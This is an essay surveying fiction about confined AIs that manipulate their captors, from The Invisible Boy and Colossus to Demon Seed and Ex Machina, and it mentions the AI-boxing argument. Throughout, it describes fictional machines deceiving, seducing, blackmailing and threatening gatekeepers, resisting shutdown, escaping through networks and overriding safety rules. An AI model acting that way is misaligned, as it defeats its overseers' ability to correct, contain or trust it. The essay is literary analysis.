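# Fiction about confined AIs that manipulate their captors, before and after Ex Machina

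## What counts as a story about a confined AI manipulating its captors?

In a story about a confined artificial intelligence (AI) manipulating its captors, people build a machine mind and shut it in, cut it off from other computers, or give it no body. The machine cannot get what it needs by force alone, so it lies, flatters, begs, seduces or threatens until somebody gives way. The plot goes back to the 1950s, and writers were still using it in 2025. Its best-known example is *Ex Machina* (2014), a film by the British novelist and screenwriter Alex Garland about a robot who escapes from her inventor's house with the help of a visitor. Most machines that turn on their makers in science fiction use force instead. In *R.U.R.* (1920), the Czech play by Karel Čapek that gave science fiction the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill most of humanity.

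The plot has four elements: a confined machine mind, a gatekeeper, something the machine wants, and a person it manipulates to get it. Confinement here means any restriction that people place on the machine, from a locked door to a rule built into its hardware. The gatekeeper is the person who has the power to release the machine or give it what it lacks. The machine wants freedom to leave, a connection to other computers, a body, or safety from the people who can switch it off. The person it manipulates is usually the gatekeeper, though it may start with a bystander and turn that person into a gatekeeper.

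Manipulation means getting a person to act through deceit, flattery, pity or desire, without open force, while coercion relies on threats, blackmail, imprisonment or violence. Some machines use both. Proteus IV, the computer in *Demon Seed* (Dean Koontz's 1973 novel, filmed by Donald Cammell in 1977), locks a woman inside her own home and then tries to win her over.

If one of the four parts is missing, the result is a different sort of story. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), who have orders to guard people from harm, manipulate humanity into idleness, but nobody has confined them. The amusement park robots in Michael Crichton's film *Westworld* (1973) start killing guests when their program malfunctions, and they don't need to persuade anybody. People who present the full plot as a claim about real machines are making the AI-boxing argument, which is that a machine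 much cleverer than its guards could talk or trick its way out of any confinement that lets it communicate.

### The premise of Ex Machina

In *Ex Machina*, Caleb Smith, a 26-year-old programmer at the search-engine company Blue Book, believes he has won a staff lottery. The prize is a week with the company's founder, Nathan Bateman, at a compound that Scientific American's *The Inner Lives of Robots* places in Alaska. The house is an underground laboratory, and Caleb's keycard opens only some of its doors. Nathan has built a robot, Ava, with a woman's face and a visibly mechanical body, and he wants Caleb to judge whether she is conscious. Ava tells Caleb that she has never been outside her room, according to the dialogue transcript in Scraps from the Loft's *Ex Machina (2014)*. Nathan explains that a power cut seals every door in the building, because otherwise anyone could open the place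 by cutting the electricity. Caleb grows fond of Ava, learns that Nathan means to wipe her memory, and secretly rewrites the security system so that the next power cut will open the doors. Ava leaves her room and kills Nathan with the help of Kyoko, a second robot whom he keeps as a servant. She then leaves Caleb trapped behind a glass door and takes the helicopter sent for him. The film ends with her in the crowd at a busy city intersection.

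The test in *Ex Machina* changes its meaning twice. Caleb expects a Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden machine and the machine passes if the judge takes it for a human being. Nathan is sure Ava would pass, so he lets Caleb see that she is a machine and asks whether he still feels she has a mind. Garland called this "a sort of post-Turing test" in NPR's *More Fear of Human Intelligence Than Artificial Intelligence in Ex Machina* (2015). Near the end Nathan admits that this too was a cover, and that he wanted to find out whether Ava could use Caleb to escape. "Ava was a rat in a maze. And I gave her one way out," he says, in a line that Bright Lights Film Journal quotes. To escape, she would need self-awareness, imagination, empathy, sexuality and skill at manipulation, and Nathan counts her success as proof of true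 AI.

That confession is a good reason to divide the history of the plot at this film. In *Demon Seed* and in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), the machine's escape surprises its maker. Nathan, by contrast, expects the attempt. He picks the man Ava will work on, hides a camera to watch the two of them plotting, and believes he has stopped the plan in time. He loses anyway, because Caleb suspected the surveillance and reprogrammed the doors a day earlier than Nathan thought. The film also reached a wide audience for a small production. It grossed more than $38 million on a budget of $15 million and won the Academy Award for visual effects. Later writers who used the plot could assume that some of their audience had already seen it.

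Garland does not think Ava is the villain. When an interviewer compared her to the femme fatale of film noir, he answered that he had made "a prison break movie", as Emblidge reports in *'Ex Machina' Director Alex Garland Wants You To Stop Calling Him an Auteur*. He said he imagined himself beside the machine in the glass box, and from there Nathan is "her jailer" and Caleb is the jailer's friend. In Tangcay's *Alex Garland talks Ex Machina* (2015), he says Ava is the hero, a prisoner trying to escape, "which is fair enough". But an author's sympathies do not settle how a story reads, as Garland concedes in both interviews. A viewer who sides with Caleb sees a lonely young man who has been used and left to die. "Captor" and "manipulation" describe what the characters do to one another, and a prisoner with good reason to escape may still lie, so the definition includes no judgement of the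 machine.

### Four kinds of confinement

The stories confine their machines in four main ways, and each way sets the machine a different problem.

A sealed computer can think and answer questions, but its operators control every communication line in or out. To escape, it needs a connection, and the gatekeeper is whoever can supply one. Proteus IV is the model case. It asks its designer for a new terminal, and when he refuses, it demands to know when it will get "out of this box".

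An AI without a body may be fully connected to computer networks and still be unable to pick up a screwdriver, so it needs people to build things or do physical tasks for it. Ultron, the AI in the superhero film *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), starts out as a voice in a laboratory's computers and spends much of the story seeking better bodies. In some stories the machine takes a human host and uses that person's body to act in the physical world.

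An AI can be confined to a simulated world, where the rooms and people are all computed and nothing can survive outside. Professor Moriarty in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* is a character on the holodeck, a chamber in which a starship's computer produces lifelike places and people, and he cannot simply walk out of the door. This kind of confinement is risky for the captors, because a machine that can imitate a room can also imitate the one they think they are standing in.

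The last kind of confinement is a rule or a hardware limit. The machine may be connected and may even control a body, but it cannot take certain actions until somebody gives permission or removes the lock. STEM, the implanted chip in Leigh Whannell's thriller *Upgrade* (2018), can move a paralysed man's limbs, but at first it needs his consent to take over. Such a limit is the easiest kind of confinement to overlook and perhaps the easiest to end, since the right person may only have to say yes.

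Actual plots mix these kinds of confinement. Proteus gets out of the sealed computer through a free terminal in its designer's house, but it still lacks a living body, and its desire for one drives the rest of the story. Ava fits none of the four kinds exactly. She has a body, she lives in the physical world, and no built-in rule keeps her from hurting Nathan, as he discovers too late. She is confined by walls, so the closest match is the sealed computer, with an apartment in place of the casing. Garland's description of the machine as "stuck in a glass box" in Emblidge's interview suggests he saw it in much the same way.

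### Where the boundary lies

HAL 9000, in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), doesn't count as a confined AI because it runs the spacecraft from the beginning. It does resemble one in some ways. It is a calm and friendly talker, it deceives the crew, and it acts because two astronauts are planning to disconnect it. But when it feels threatened, it uses its control of the ship. It kills one astronaut with a space pod, cuts off life support to the crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let the surviving astronaut, David Bowman, back on board. Bowman has to force his way in through an emergency airlock.

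HAL is left out because it never tries to get anyone to lift the restriction it is under, though there is a fair objection to this. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, HAL has orders to hide the mission's true purpose from Bowman and his colleague Frank Poole, and these orders conflict with its general duty to report accurately. That is the same kind of restriction as STEM's. But HAL responds by trying to kill the crew, reasoning that with them dead it would no longer have to lie. It does not plead with Mission Control or try to win Bowman's sympathy so that he will release it from the secret.

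Skynet, the enemy in James Cameron's *Terminator* films (from 1984), is a simpler case. Its makers build it to control the US military. Once it becomes conscious, it uses that control to start a war of extermination, so it doesn't need to manipulate anyone into freeing it.

A practical way to draw the line is to ask whether the machine depends on a human being to do something, willingly or not, that it cannot do for itself. HAL and Skynet can pursue their ends without anyone's help. Three other machines have so much freedom that they might seem to belong with them, yet they do depend on people:

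| Machine | Where it is free | Where it is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| P-1, *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) | It runs on about 20,000 mainframes across the United States | It cannot take direct control of a secure government computer that it believes it needs for long-term survival |
| Ultron, *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | It moves through the internet | It cannot make the body it wants without a human scientist |
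| STEM, *Upgrade* (2018) | It secretly directs its own inventor | It sits on a chip and at first needs its host's permission to take over his body |

P-1 has already managed a network escape, which means leaving one computer by copying or spreading into others connected to it. Its reach makes it one of the freest machines in the genre. But programs cannot build hardware or walk past a security desk, so P-1 works out that it needs a person and goes back to Gregory Burgess, the programmer who wrote it. STEM belongs for a similar reason. However much it controls behind the scenes, a rule blocks what it wants most, and it has to manipulate a man into removing that rule. Ultron is the weakest fit of the three because it roams at will for most of the film and relies heavily on force. It still belongs because its wish for a body leads it to a human being, and because its freedom on the network makes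 a useful contrast with machines that never get a connection.

### Five questions for each story

The same five questions can be put to every story in the family, and the answers show where one differs from another:

1. What confines the machine?
2. Who is the gatekeeper?
3. What does the machine want?
4. What does it do to the person?
5. How does it end?

*Ex Machina* shows that confinement and the role of gatekeeper are less simple than they look. Ava is confined by doors and by the rule that governs them in a power cut. The rule is the weak part, because she can cause power cuts by reversing the current through the plates that charge her batteries. Nathan owns the house and carries the card that opens everything, while Caleb arrives with so little authority that he is not even allowed to use the telephone. Caleb becomes the gatekeeper on the night when Nathan drinks himself unconscious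 and Caleb takes his card. In other stories too, it is useful to ask when a person acquired the power to open the door and who arranged it.

The events of the film fit at least two readings of what Ava wants. In the Scraps from the Loft transcript, she tells Caleb that she would like to visit a busy city intersection because it would offer a "concentrated but shifting view of human life", and the film ends with her at one. This suggests that she wants to see the outside world for its own sake. But Nathan also plans to overwrite her memories when he builds the next model, which would give a machine reason to escape no matter what else it cared about. On this reading, survival and freedom are instrumental goals, meaning that she wants them as a means to some other end, as she would with almost any aim.

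The fourth question covers both the machine's method and the state in which it leaves its victim. Ava never threatens Caleb. She gives him reasons to pity and desire her, and uses violence only against Nathan, who was never going to let her out. The ending has to be described separately for each character, because the machine's release may leave the gatekeeper trapped. Ava is last seen among people who take her for a woman, while Caleb is still behind the glass in the house.

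## Where did the plot come from before Demon Seed?

The children's film *The Invisible Boy*, directed by Herman Hoffman for MGM, brought the plot to the cinema in 1957. Its producer, Nicholas Nayfack, wanted another film for Robby the Robot, the popular mechanical butler from *Forbidden Planet* (1956), and his screenwriter worked Robby into a magazine story by Edmund Cooper. According to Conlan (2023), in *The Invisible Boy (Pan Productions, MGM, 1957)*, the original story apparently had no robot. The villain is a room-sized computer, which SF Encyclopedia's *Invisible Boy, The* describes as malign, fully aware and "probably the first such AI in movies". Over the next fifteen years, novelists supplied most of the other parts of the plot, though rarely more than one or two in the same book.

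### A computer that borrows its maker's son

In *The Invisible Boy*, according to TCM's account of the film, Dr Tom Merrinoe keeps a computer containing the sum of human knowledge in an underground laboratory at the Stoneman Institute of Mathematics. Only he has authority to operate it, and he assures visiting Pentagon officers that it cannot act independently. The officers rely on its calculations even before it tries to manipulate anyone. They ask it to check their fuel estimates for an experimental rocket, and when it returns a different figure, they adjust the rocket to match.

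Merrinoe himself gives the computer its first opportunity. His ten-year-old son, Timmie, cannot learn mathematics, so Merrinoe asks the computer for advice. It replies that it cannot reach a conclusion without direct contact with the boy. Merrinoe leaves the two of them alone one Saturday afternoon, and the computer hypnotises Timmie with its lights. That evening the boy beats his father at chess.

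Timmie also learns how to repair Robby, whose parts the institute's scientists had written off as junk. Robby has a "basic directive" that forbids him to harm anyone. This annoys Timmie because it stops Robby from building a kite large enough for a boy to ride. Timmie takes him to the computer to have the directive changed, and the computer makes Robby obey its orders instead of Timmie's. Timmie doesn't notice the change, and he gets his kite and then a potion that makes him invisible. Meanwhile, Eder writes in *The Invisible Boy (1957)*, Robby seems to follow a second, much quieter set of orders.

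After that the computer turns to force. Robby abducts the institute's scientists and several officers one at a time and plants electronic receivers in their brains. A doctor finds one of the receivers in the body of a murdered colonel. When Merrinoe tries to warn the president by telephone, colleagues under the computer's control pull him away and report that all is well. These men come close to being hosts. This mind control is not manipulation in the sense used here, because the victim no longer decides anything, but the plot still depends on manipulation, because the computer has to trick a child before it can use Robby to perform the surgery.

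The computer lacks a number that only Merrinoe knows. TCM describes the number as the key to the computer's information and to the military rocket, Conlan as the code that unlocks all the machine's functions. The computer announces that it is holding Timmie for ransom and gives Merrinoe forty-eight hours. He works out that it plans to ride the rocket into orbit and control the Earth from there. Once Timmie is in space aboard the rocket, the computer shows Merrinoe a live picture of Robby looming over him and threatens to have the boy tortured.

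Robby refuses, either out of affection for Timmie or because of what remains of his first directive, and the boy and the robot return to Earth in a glider. Father and son go to the laboratory to destroy the computer, which hypnotises them and orders Robby to kill them. Robby smashes the computer instead. The ending depends on a safety rule that the computer believed it had removed, so the film presents built-in rules more favourably than most later versions of the plot do.

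The computer also seems to have helped upgrade itself, though accounts differ on how. Fantasy Literature's *The Invisible Boy directed by Herman Hoffman* dates its construction to 29 years before the story. Conlan reports that Merrinoe discovers from its punch-cards that it has altered itself seven times in those years, each time overriding programming meant to limit it. Theme Ontology's *The Invisible Boy story* also says that the machine reprogrammed itself, and that this made it sentient. TCM attributes its personality to changes in its design without saying who made them. If engineers made the changes on the computer's advice, it had been manipulating its captors for decades before it met Timmie, but if it rewrote its own programs unaided, it deceived them only by keeping quiet. Either way, Merrinoe was wrong to assure his visitors that it could not act independently.

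### Moving the experiment away from people

Merrinoe's laboratory is secure against spies, but it is close enough to home that he can bring his son in at the weekend. In Frank Herbert's *Destination: Void* (magazine 1965, book 1966), the planners keep the experiment as far from everyone as they can. During an earlier attempt to build a conscious machine, on an island in Puget Sound, a message came reading "Rogue consciousness!", people were slaughtered, and then the island disappeared. The scientists now work from the Moon and send each new attempt out on a spaceship.

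The crew are clones, and the scientists have raised them to believe that they will settle a planet of the star Tau Ceti, where no habitable planet exists. A living human brain without a body runs the ship. It fails, as do both of its replacements, and the last one goes mad and kills three people. The scientists planned these breakdowns to force the crew to build an artificial consciousness. The survivors cannot go on without a brain to run the ship, and they expect an order to destroy themselves if they turn back. Only Raja Flattery, the chaplain-psychiatrist, knows the real purpose of the voyage. Six earlier ships have gone out and failed.

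Herbert added a purpose-built container to the plot, where a dangerous mind can be created and, if necessary, blown up with its makers. The crew are prisoners there too, and nearly all the deceit in the book comes from human planners, who lie to the crew to make them desperate enough to succeed. The crew do succeed, and the new mind demands worship from them, as Conlan notes. In the sequel, *The Jesus Incident* (1979), it can manipulate space and time. Only distance had confined it, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone to release it.

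Machines that take the place of God were already a stock idea. Conlan retells an old science-fiction joke in which scientists build a computer containing all human knowledge and ask it whether there is a God. It answers, "There is now." Martin Caidin used the idea in the title of *The God Machine* (1968), about Project 79, a top-secret US government programme to create artificial intelligence. Steve Rand, a cybernetics technician who helped devise the project, survives an attempt on his life before he realises that Project 79 has become sentient and is trying to control human minds and take over the world. He sets out to destroy it with help from a security agent and a mathematician.

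Caidin's machine seeks the same kind of control as the one in *The Invisible Boy*, but it is part of a secret government project. Secrecy confines the project and also protects it, because the few people who know enough to raise an alarm are the ones the machine can most easily reach, so Rand cannot assume that any colleague is loyal.

### A computer sealed against its owners

In *Colossus* (1966), by the British writer D. F. Jones, a computer is sealed off to keep people out. Charles Forbin has designed it to control the nuclear weapons of the United States of North America, whose government has buried it in the Rocky Mountains. In Joseph Sargent's film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), it also has its own reactor and a radioactive moat. The government believes that irreversible control by a machine without emotions will make the world safer, which requires that nobody, including the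 designers, be able to interfere. Forbin has doubts. *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019) summarises a version in which a colleague suggests banning *Frankenstein* for scientists, and Forbin answers that it ought to be required reading for everyone else.

Colossus starts with enormous power, as Skynet does, and belongs among the confined machines only because people control whether it can communicate with Guardian, a similar Soviet system. Soon after activation, Colossus reports that Guardian exists and asks for a direct line to it. Forbin sees the request as consistent with the computer's defensive mission, and both governments agree. The two machines start with simple mathematics and are soon exchanging theories that nobody on either side can follow. The American and Soviet leaders become alarmed and cut the line.

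The computers demand their line back. When the leaders refuse, each machine launches a nuclear missile at the other's country, and they will not shoot the missiles down until the line is open again. The leaders give in. In the novel, the computers then destroy both missiles, though the explosions still kill thousands of people. In the film, one missile gets through and destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. Colossus thus gets its connection first by asking politely, which works only because the request looks like part of its job, and then by coercion.

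Colossus then makes Forbin its prisoner and spokesman, and monitors him constantly through cameras and microphones. Forbin needs a way to talk to the colleagues who are planning sabotage, so he tells the computer that humans need regular sex, a matter Dellinger describes as beyond its understanding. Colossus then allows visits from a fellow scientist, Cleo Markham. In the film, the two pretend to be lovers so that Colossus will leave them unobserved in bed, where they exchange messages, and they eventually begin a real love affair.

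Forbin's deception of Colossus reverses the roles in the manipulation plot. The prisoner is human, and he deceives his machine gatekeeper by appealing to a need that it cannot check for itself. Ava does much the same to Caleb in *Ex Machina*, except that she exploits a need he really has, whereas Colossus feels nothing for Forbin and accepts his account of human biology. The deception gives Forbin privacy, but he remains a prisoner. The conspirators try to disable the missiles under cover of routine maintenance, but Colossus detects the plan. In the novel, it detonates a warhead in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile.

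Colossus never hides its purpose. It tells Forbin that people will come to respect and even love it, and he replies "Never!", although the novel ends with the word repeated as a question. The Dissolve's *Part Eight* traces the disaster to a machine that follows its mission literally and misses the intent, so that it prevents war by abolishing freedom. In Jones's third volume, *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), Forbin's circle has wiped the computer's memory, but Martians have arrived to take half of Earth's oxygen, and Forbin and a colleague secretly set about switching it on again without anyone tricking them into it.

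### HARLIE and the threat of shutdown

*When HARLIE Was One* (1972), by the American novelist David Gerrold, has very little violence. Gerrold assembled the book from four stories that the magazine *Galaxy* had printed since 1969. HARLIE, short for Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents, is meant to be the first self-aware computer able to program itself. David Auberson, a psychologist at the company that built it, is responsible for raising it from childhood to adulthood, with help from the engineer Don Handley.

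*When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (Novotny, 2019) describes the two men trying to find out why HARLIE keeps breaking into strange poetry. A blog review with the same title (2019) explains that HARLIE is distorting its own senses, rather as a person might with drugs, to understand human beings through the irrational. This exasperates Auberson, who designed HARLIE to be rational. HARLIE then asks him what the purpose of human existence is, and he cannot answer. HARLIE is not trying to escape, but it has been studying its keeper at least as closely as he has been studying it.

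HARLIE is in danger because it is expensive. Carl Elzer, a new board member, suggests switching it off and selling the parts, and Dorne, the chairman, is inclined to agree. They tell Auberson to show that HARLIE can earn a profit, although they have already decided against HARLIE. People resist Merrinoe's computer and Colossus out of fear, whereas Elzer at first wants to shut HARLIE down because it loses money. Fear becomes a motive later. According to the blog review, HARLIE finds a way to support itself by controlling other computers, which gives the company a new reason to turn it off.

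Meanwhile, Auberson discovers that HARLIE is connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them. It has also been matchmaking between him and Annie Stimson, Dorne's executive secretary, and secretly corresponding with Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose "hyper-state" process made HARLIE's self-awareness possible. Novotny takes the matchmaking as a sign that HARLIE wants Auberson to know what it is doing, since HARLIE makes so little effort to hide it. The matchmaking also brings the chairman's secretary close to HARLIE's chief defender. Auberson and Handley begin to worry that they have lost control.

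Threatened with shutdown and told by Auberson that it must show a profit, HARLIE has 180,000 feet of specifications printed for the G.O.D. machine, or Graphic Omniscient Device. The plans cover the construction in minute detail and cause an uproar in the company's branches across the country. The finished device would give HARLIE access to all knowledge, so that it could solve any problem people brought to it. Auberson believes in it completely. The essay *Book Review* describes the board meeting in the revised edition, where he promises answers of absolute certainty and tells the directors that G.O.D. could manage their businesses from day to day.

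The board looks certain to refuse until Kroft reveals that he is a major shareholder and bullies the directors into accepting the project. HARLIE's letters have worked. Once the decision is safe, the people who fought for the machine learn that it will be useful mainly to HARLIE and won't be the salvation Auberson imagined. HARLIE had been manipulating them throughout. Auberson reflects that humanity may have to find a new game.

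HARLIE's deception falls short of an outright lie. The directors asked for something valuable and HARLIE designed it, but they did not understand who would benefit. Nor could they build it and then sell HARLIE for parts, since the plan gives HARLIE the task of using all that knowledge. HARLIE doesn't need to be let out. It needs its owners to leave the power on, and the surest way to arrange that is to become part of something they want. It also helps that, until the end, HARLIE looks like an innocent enthusiast who has taken a remark about profits too literally and overlooked the chaos it was causing.

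*Book Review* mentions that HARLIE uses blackmail, which angers Auberson, who senses damage to the affection of a father and a son. A blurb on Worlds Without End describes HARLIE as having ethics but "by his own admission, no morals". The essay criticizes HARLIE for claiming to serve humanity while seeking "the power to choose what services shall be provided", and Gerrold for presenting this as a triumph. The last twist suggests that Gerrold was more wary, since Auberson has been used even though he has won everything he argued for.

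The book is also notable in the history of computing for a program called VIRUS, which one character describes. It ran on a computer equipped with an automatic telephone dialler. The program dialled numbers at random until another such computer answered, wrote a VIRUS program into it, and erased itself from the first machine. The second computer then began dialling. VIRUS was hard to remove, and its author also sold a program called VACCINE.

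Gerrold's program deletes itself from each machine when it moves to the next, whereas a modern virus inserts copies of itself into other programs and leaves the original in place. P-1, five years later, keeps the machines it enters. For readers in 1972, many of whom had never used a computer, the telephone calls made it easy to picture how one machine could reach another. The Oxford English Dictionary dates the term "virus" to Gerrold's novel, but the name had been used earlier. *Antedating "virus" of the computer type* (Mullins, 2019) points to Gregory Benford's story "The Scarred Man", printed in May 1970, in which a man plants a program he calls VIRUS.

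Gerrold published a revised version, *Release 2.0*, in 1988. McCandlish says in *Antedating "virus" of the computer type* that the overall plot is the same, but the writing is tighter and the science is closer to where AI research was heading. The machine's name now stands for Human Analog Replication, Lethetic Intelligence Engine. In the preface to a 2014 reissue, Gerrold says he has rewritten much of the dialogue and advises readers to avoid the original. Auberson's remark about a new game appears in accounts of both versions, so the outcome seems to be the same. In the later version, only HARLIE understands that the G.O.D. machine will leave HARLIE as remote from people as God is, and HARLIE dislikes the prospect.

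### What the plot had and lacked in 1972

By 1972 writers had already used most of the plot's elements: the sealed computer, the container built for a dangerous experiment, the single person who holds the code, the request for a connection, the threat of shutdown and the hostage. They had also shown a machine overriding a safety rule and gaining access to other computers. The methods of persuasion ranged from hypnotising a child to sending a board of directors a business plan. But none of the stories had a machine that combined most of these elements and used them on one person.

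Their machines also want oddly similar things. The computer in *The Invisible Boy* wants to be in orbit, Colossus orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight, and HARLIE designs itself a device that knows everything. Each wants to be a bigger or better-placed computer, and none wants the living body that Proteus IV seeks a year after HARLIE. When the computer in *The Invisible Boy* needs hands, it borrows a robot's.

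Sympathy for the machine had only begun to matter in these stories. Auberson comes closest to the later gatekeepers, because he thinks of HARLIE as a person and becomes depressed when he expects it to die. Sexual desire appears only between humans. Forbin and Cleo pretend to be lovers to fool a computer, and HARLIE brings Auberson and Annie together. None of the five machines tries to make its gatekeeper fall in love with it. No one in these stories locks a machine inside a simulated world, although Daniel F. Galouye had already put artificial minds in one in his novel *Simulacron-3* (1964). The closest parallel is the crew of Herbert's ship, real people aboard a real spacecraft bound for a colony that can never exist.

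## How does Proteus IV get out of its box in Demon Seed?

In *Demon Seed*, Proteus IV escapes through a computer terminal that its designer has left connected in his basement, without anyone agreeing to release it. Most of its threats and persuasion come afterwards, when it imprisons the designer's wife, Susan Harris, in her automated house and wants her to bear a child in which it can go on living. Susan faces nearly all the methods that earlier writers had spread over several books and many victims.

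The story exists in three versions. Dean Koontz wrote the original novel in 1972, and Bantam published it in paperback in 1973. Donald Cammell's film, written by Robert Jaffe and Roger O. Hirson, came out in April 1977. It stars Julie Christie as Susan, with Robert Vaughn as the uncredited voice of the computer. Koontz rewrote the whole book for a 1997 reissue. The escape is clearest in the film.

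### The terminal in the basement

In the film, Alex Harris has built Proteus for a company called ICON, with corporate and military money. The machine is partly organic. Popshifter's *There Is No Alfred, Only Proteus* (2011) describes a synthetic cortex that runs on artificial RNA. In less than four days, Proteus works out a cure for leukaemia, the disease that killed Alex and Susan's young daughter. The sponsors have promised Alex a fifth of the machine's time for pure research and want the rest for projects such as mining the ocean floor.

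Alex is also separating from Susan, a child psychologist who thinks the project has made him cold. According to Lenin Imports' *Demon Seed*, before he leaves the house he phones a colleague, Walter Gabler, and asks him to shut down the terminal in the basement laboratory. In Popshifter's account, he asks Gabler only to put it in maintenance mode, but the terminal stays wired to Proteus either way.

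Soon after its first demonstration to the sponsors, Proteus asks to speak to Alex and wants him to explain the mining project. Alex replies that he developed Proteus to answer questions, not to ask them. Proteus then requests a terminal of its own to study human beings, but Alex says that none is free. TCM's *Demon Seed* quotes its response as "When are you going to let me out of this box?" Alex laughs for some time, and Mawr Gorshin's *Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* notes that Proteus shows him his own laughter on a screen. Alex switches the machine off and leaves. Proteus then turns itself back on and says that it knows where to find a free terminal.

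Alex wrongly assumes that Proteus is off because he switched it off, and that the basement terminal is closed because he asked a colleague to close it. Proteus can turn itself back on and reopen the terminal. Alex is more cautious than the governments in *Colossus*, which gave their computer the communication line it asked for. He refuses Proteus's request, but he never checks whether it can get what it asked for without him.

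That night the terminal starts up and the house alarm wakes Susan. Alfred, the voice-operated computer that runs the house, tells her nothing is wrong. In the morning her coffee comes out wrong, so she telephones Walter and asks him to check the system. Then the front door stops responding to her, the telephone stops working, and Proteus announces that she may not leave. She tries to cut the power and force a door, and an electric shock knocks her out. Joshua, a robot arm Alex has mounted on a motorised wheelchair, carries her to the basement, where she wakes strapped to a bed while Proteus examines her.

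The confinement works so well because it uses the security system Alex paid for, including steel shutters meant to keep burglars out, which now trap Susan inside. Alex doesn't check on his wife because he thinks the house is "more secure than Fort Knox", a line quoted in *The tradwife-ghost in the machine* (Isaacson, 2025). Isaacson adds that Alex never taught Susan how the security devices work.

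When Walter comes to the house, Proteus shows him a moving image of Susan that assures him, in her voice, that she is well. Frame Rated compares the trick to a deepfake. Walter could have raised the alarm, but Proteus gets him to leave without a threat by showing him what he hoped to see. Meanwhile, it uses the basement workshop to build a body of linked metal triangles that is stronger than Joshua and can fold into almost any shape. Walter remains suspicious and comes back. He fights off Joshua and uses a mirror to turn a laser beam against one of the cameras, but the new machine closes around him and beheads him.

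### Threats and persuasion

Proteus is now out of the box that Alex had in mind, but it has two reasons to go further. It has no senses beyond cameras and microphones, and BAMPFA, the film archive in Berkeley, quotes its complaint that it "cannot feel the sun on my face". It has also refused to plan the mine, and its owners will not keep an expensive computer that disobeys them. A child would solve both problems. As Frame Rated points out, people can switch off a machine, but they would have to kill a living child to get rid of it. Susan is therefore the gatekeeper of a second confinement, because she can give Proteus the living body it lacks.

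Proteus begins by coercing Susan. When she throws her breakfast at the lenses it watches her through, it orders her to clean them, and when she refuses, it heats the kitchen until the floor burns her. She holds out for hours before she collapses, and the machine of triangles breaks up through the floor to fetch her. Later Proteus gives her what TCM describes as an ultimatum that she can cooperate or it will alter her brain so that she does.

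Proteus tries to persuade Susan by appealing to her grief and to its own good works. It reminds her of her dead daughter, whom its cure might have saved, and says the child will look like the girl. It shows her distant galaxies. It also presents itself as a protector of the sea and of future generations, having told Alex that it would not assist in "the rape of the earth". The AI researcher David Pynadath recounts that it takes over a communications satellite to make the same case on television. Susan cannot dismiss Proteus as a simple liar, because the cure exists and the mine would do great damage.

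In one scene, Proteus combines threat and deceit. Susan holds a carving knife and says she will kill herself rather than bear the child. Amy, a young patient of hers, then rings the doorbell, and Proteus threatens to kill the girl unless Susan puts the knife down. The screens show Amy dying of an electric shock. Once Susan has dropped the knife, Proteus reveals that the footage is false and Amy is unharmed. According to McKenzie in *Enter the Blue Void*, Proteus then tells Susan that she does not understand "the mathematics of necessity" and that it would destroy 10,000 children to ensure the birth of its own.

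Pynadath (2008), in *Evil AI @ The Movies*, reads this half-seriously as game theory, in which a threat works only if the other side believes it. In his account, Proteus sees that Susan's threat of suicide is empty and ignores it, while its own threats are credible because it has carried out the earlier ones. That credibility explains why the false footage succeeds. Proteus has already burned and shocked Susan, so she has no reason to think it is bluffing. His claim about the suicide threat is less convincing, because if Proteus had thought she would not use the knife, it would not have needed to stage a child's death to get the knife out of her hand.

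### Why the film makes Proteus ask

Proteus could impregnate Susan by force at any time after it captures her, but it keeps trying to win her agreement because it needs her to love the child. The practical reason, according to Pynadath, is that somebody has to raise the child and Proteus doesn't expect to survive long enough to do so. Little White Lies' *Why Demon Seed is the perfect companion piece to…* quotes Proteus telling Susan that the child will learn from her "what it is to be human". Proteus can't rely on threats, because once ICON has shut it down, only Susan's own wish to keep the baby alive will stop her from killing it.

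Susan eventually stops resisting. Frame Rated says that she consents "albeit under prolonged duress", which stretches the ordinary meaning of consent. She has watched what she took to be a child's murder, she cannot leave, and she knows that Proteus may operate on her brain if she refuses. It has already used electrodes to reach her amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. The threat of surgery also weakens the film's explanation, because a machine that can make her cooperate by altering her brain might be able to make her love the child that way too.

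Proteus then impregnates Susan with sperm it synthesised from her own cells and recoded. The pregnancy lasts 28 days. Proteus takes the newborn away before she can see it and puts it in an incubator to finish growing.

Proteus gives itself away when it borrows a telescope array to impress Susan by showing her the galaxies, and ICON's people notice. They decide to shut it down. Alex finally works out where Proteus has been and drives home. Proteus tells the couple to leave the child in the incubator for five days, then goes silent. In some accounts it destroys itself, while in McKenzie's the scientists terminate it.

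Susan immediately tries to kill the child by breaking the artificial cord that feeds it, while Alex tries to hold her back. A figure covered in metal plates climbs out and falls over. Alex pulls the plates from its face and finds a girl who looks like their dead daughter and says "I'm alive" in Proteus's voice.

The persuasion fails by Proteus's own standard, because the mother whose love it needed attacks the child before she has seen its face. The child survives because of its likeness. McKenzie observes that neither parent tries again to kill it once a human child lies in front of them. Alex, who never agreed to any of Proteus's plan, picks the girl up. Proteus judged correctly what would protect it, but the face alone would have been enough.

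### Three versions of one captivity

The two novels tell much the same story with different narrators. The Bedlam Files compares all three versions, and Mawr Gorshin goes through the 1997 book chapter by chapter.

| | Novel, 1973 | Film, 1977 | Rewritten novel, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells it | Susan's side of the story alternates with first-person passages by Proteus | The camera, at times from Proteus's viewpoint | Proteus alone |
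| Susan | A recluse who fears men; her uncle abused her in childhood | A child psychologist separated from Alex | A divorced recluse who designs virtual reality games; her father abused her in childhood |
| How Proteus acts physically | Tendrils | Joshua and the machine of metal triangles | Shenk, a convict whose body it controls |
| How it works on Susan's mind | Hypnotic suggestion | Threats, false images, appeals to grief | Courtship, excuses and threats |
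| Who tries to help her | A visitor; the tendrils squeeze him to death | Walter; the machine beheads him | Fritz Arling, who manages the household; Shenk kills him with a cleaver |
| The child | Susan miscarries, and Proteus forces a second pregnancy | A girl who speaks with Proteus's voice | A body that Proteus never manages to enter |
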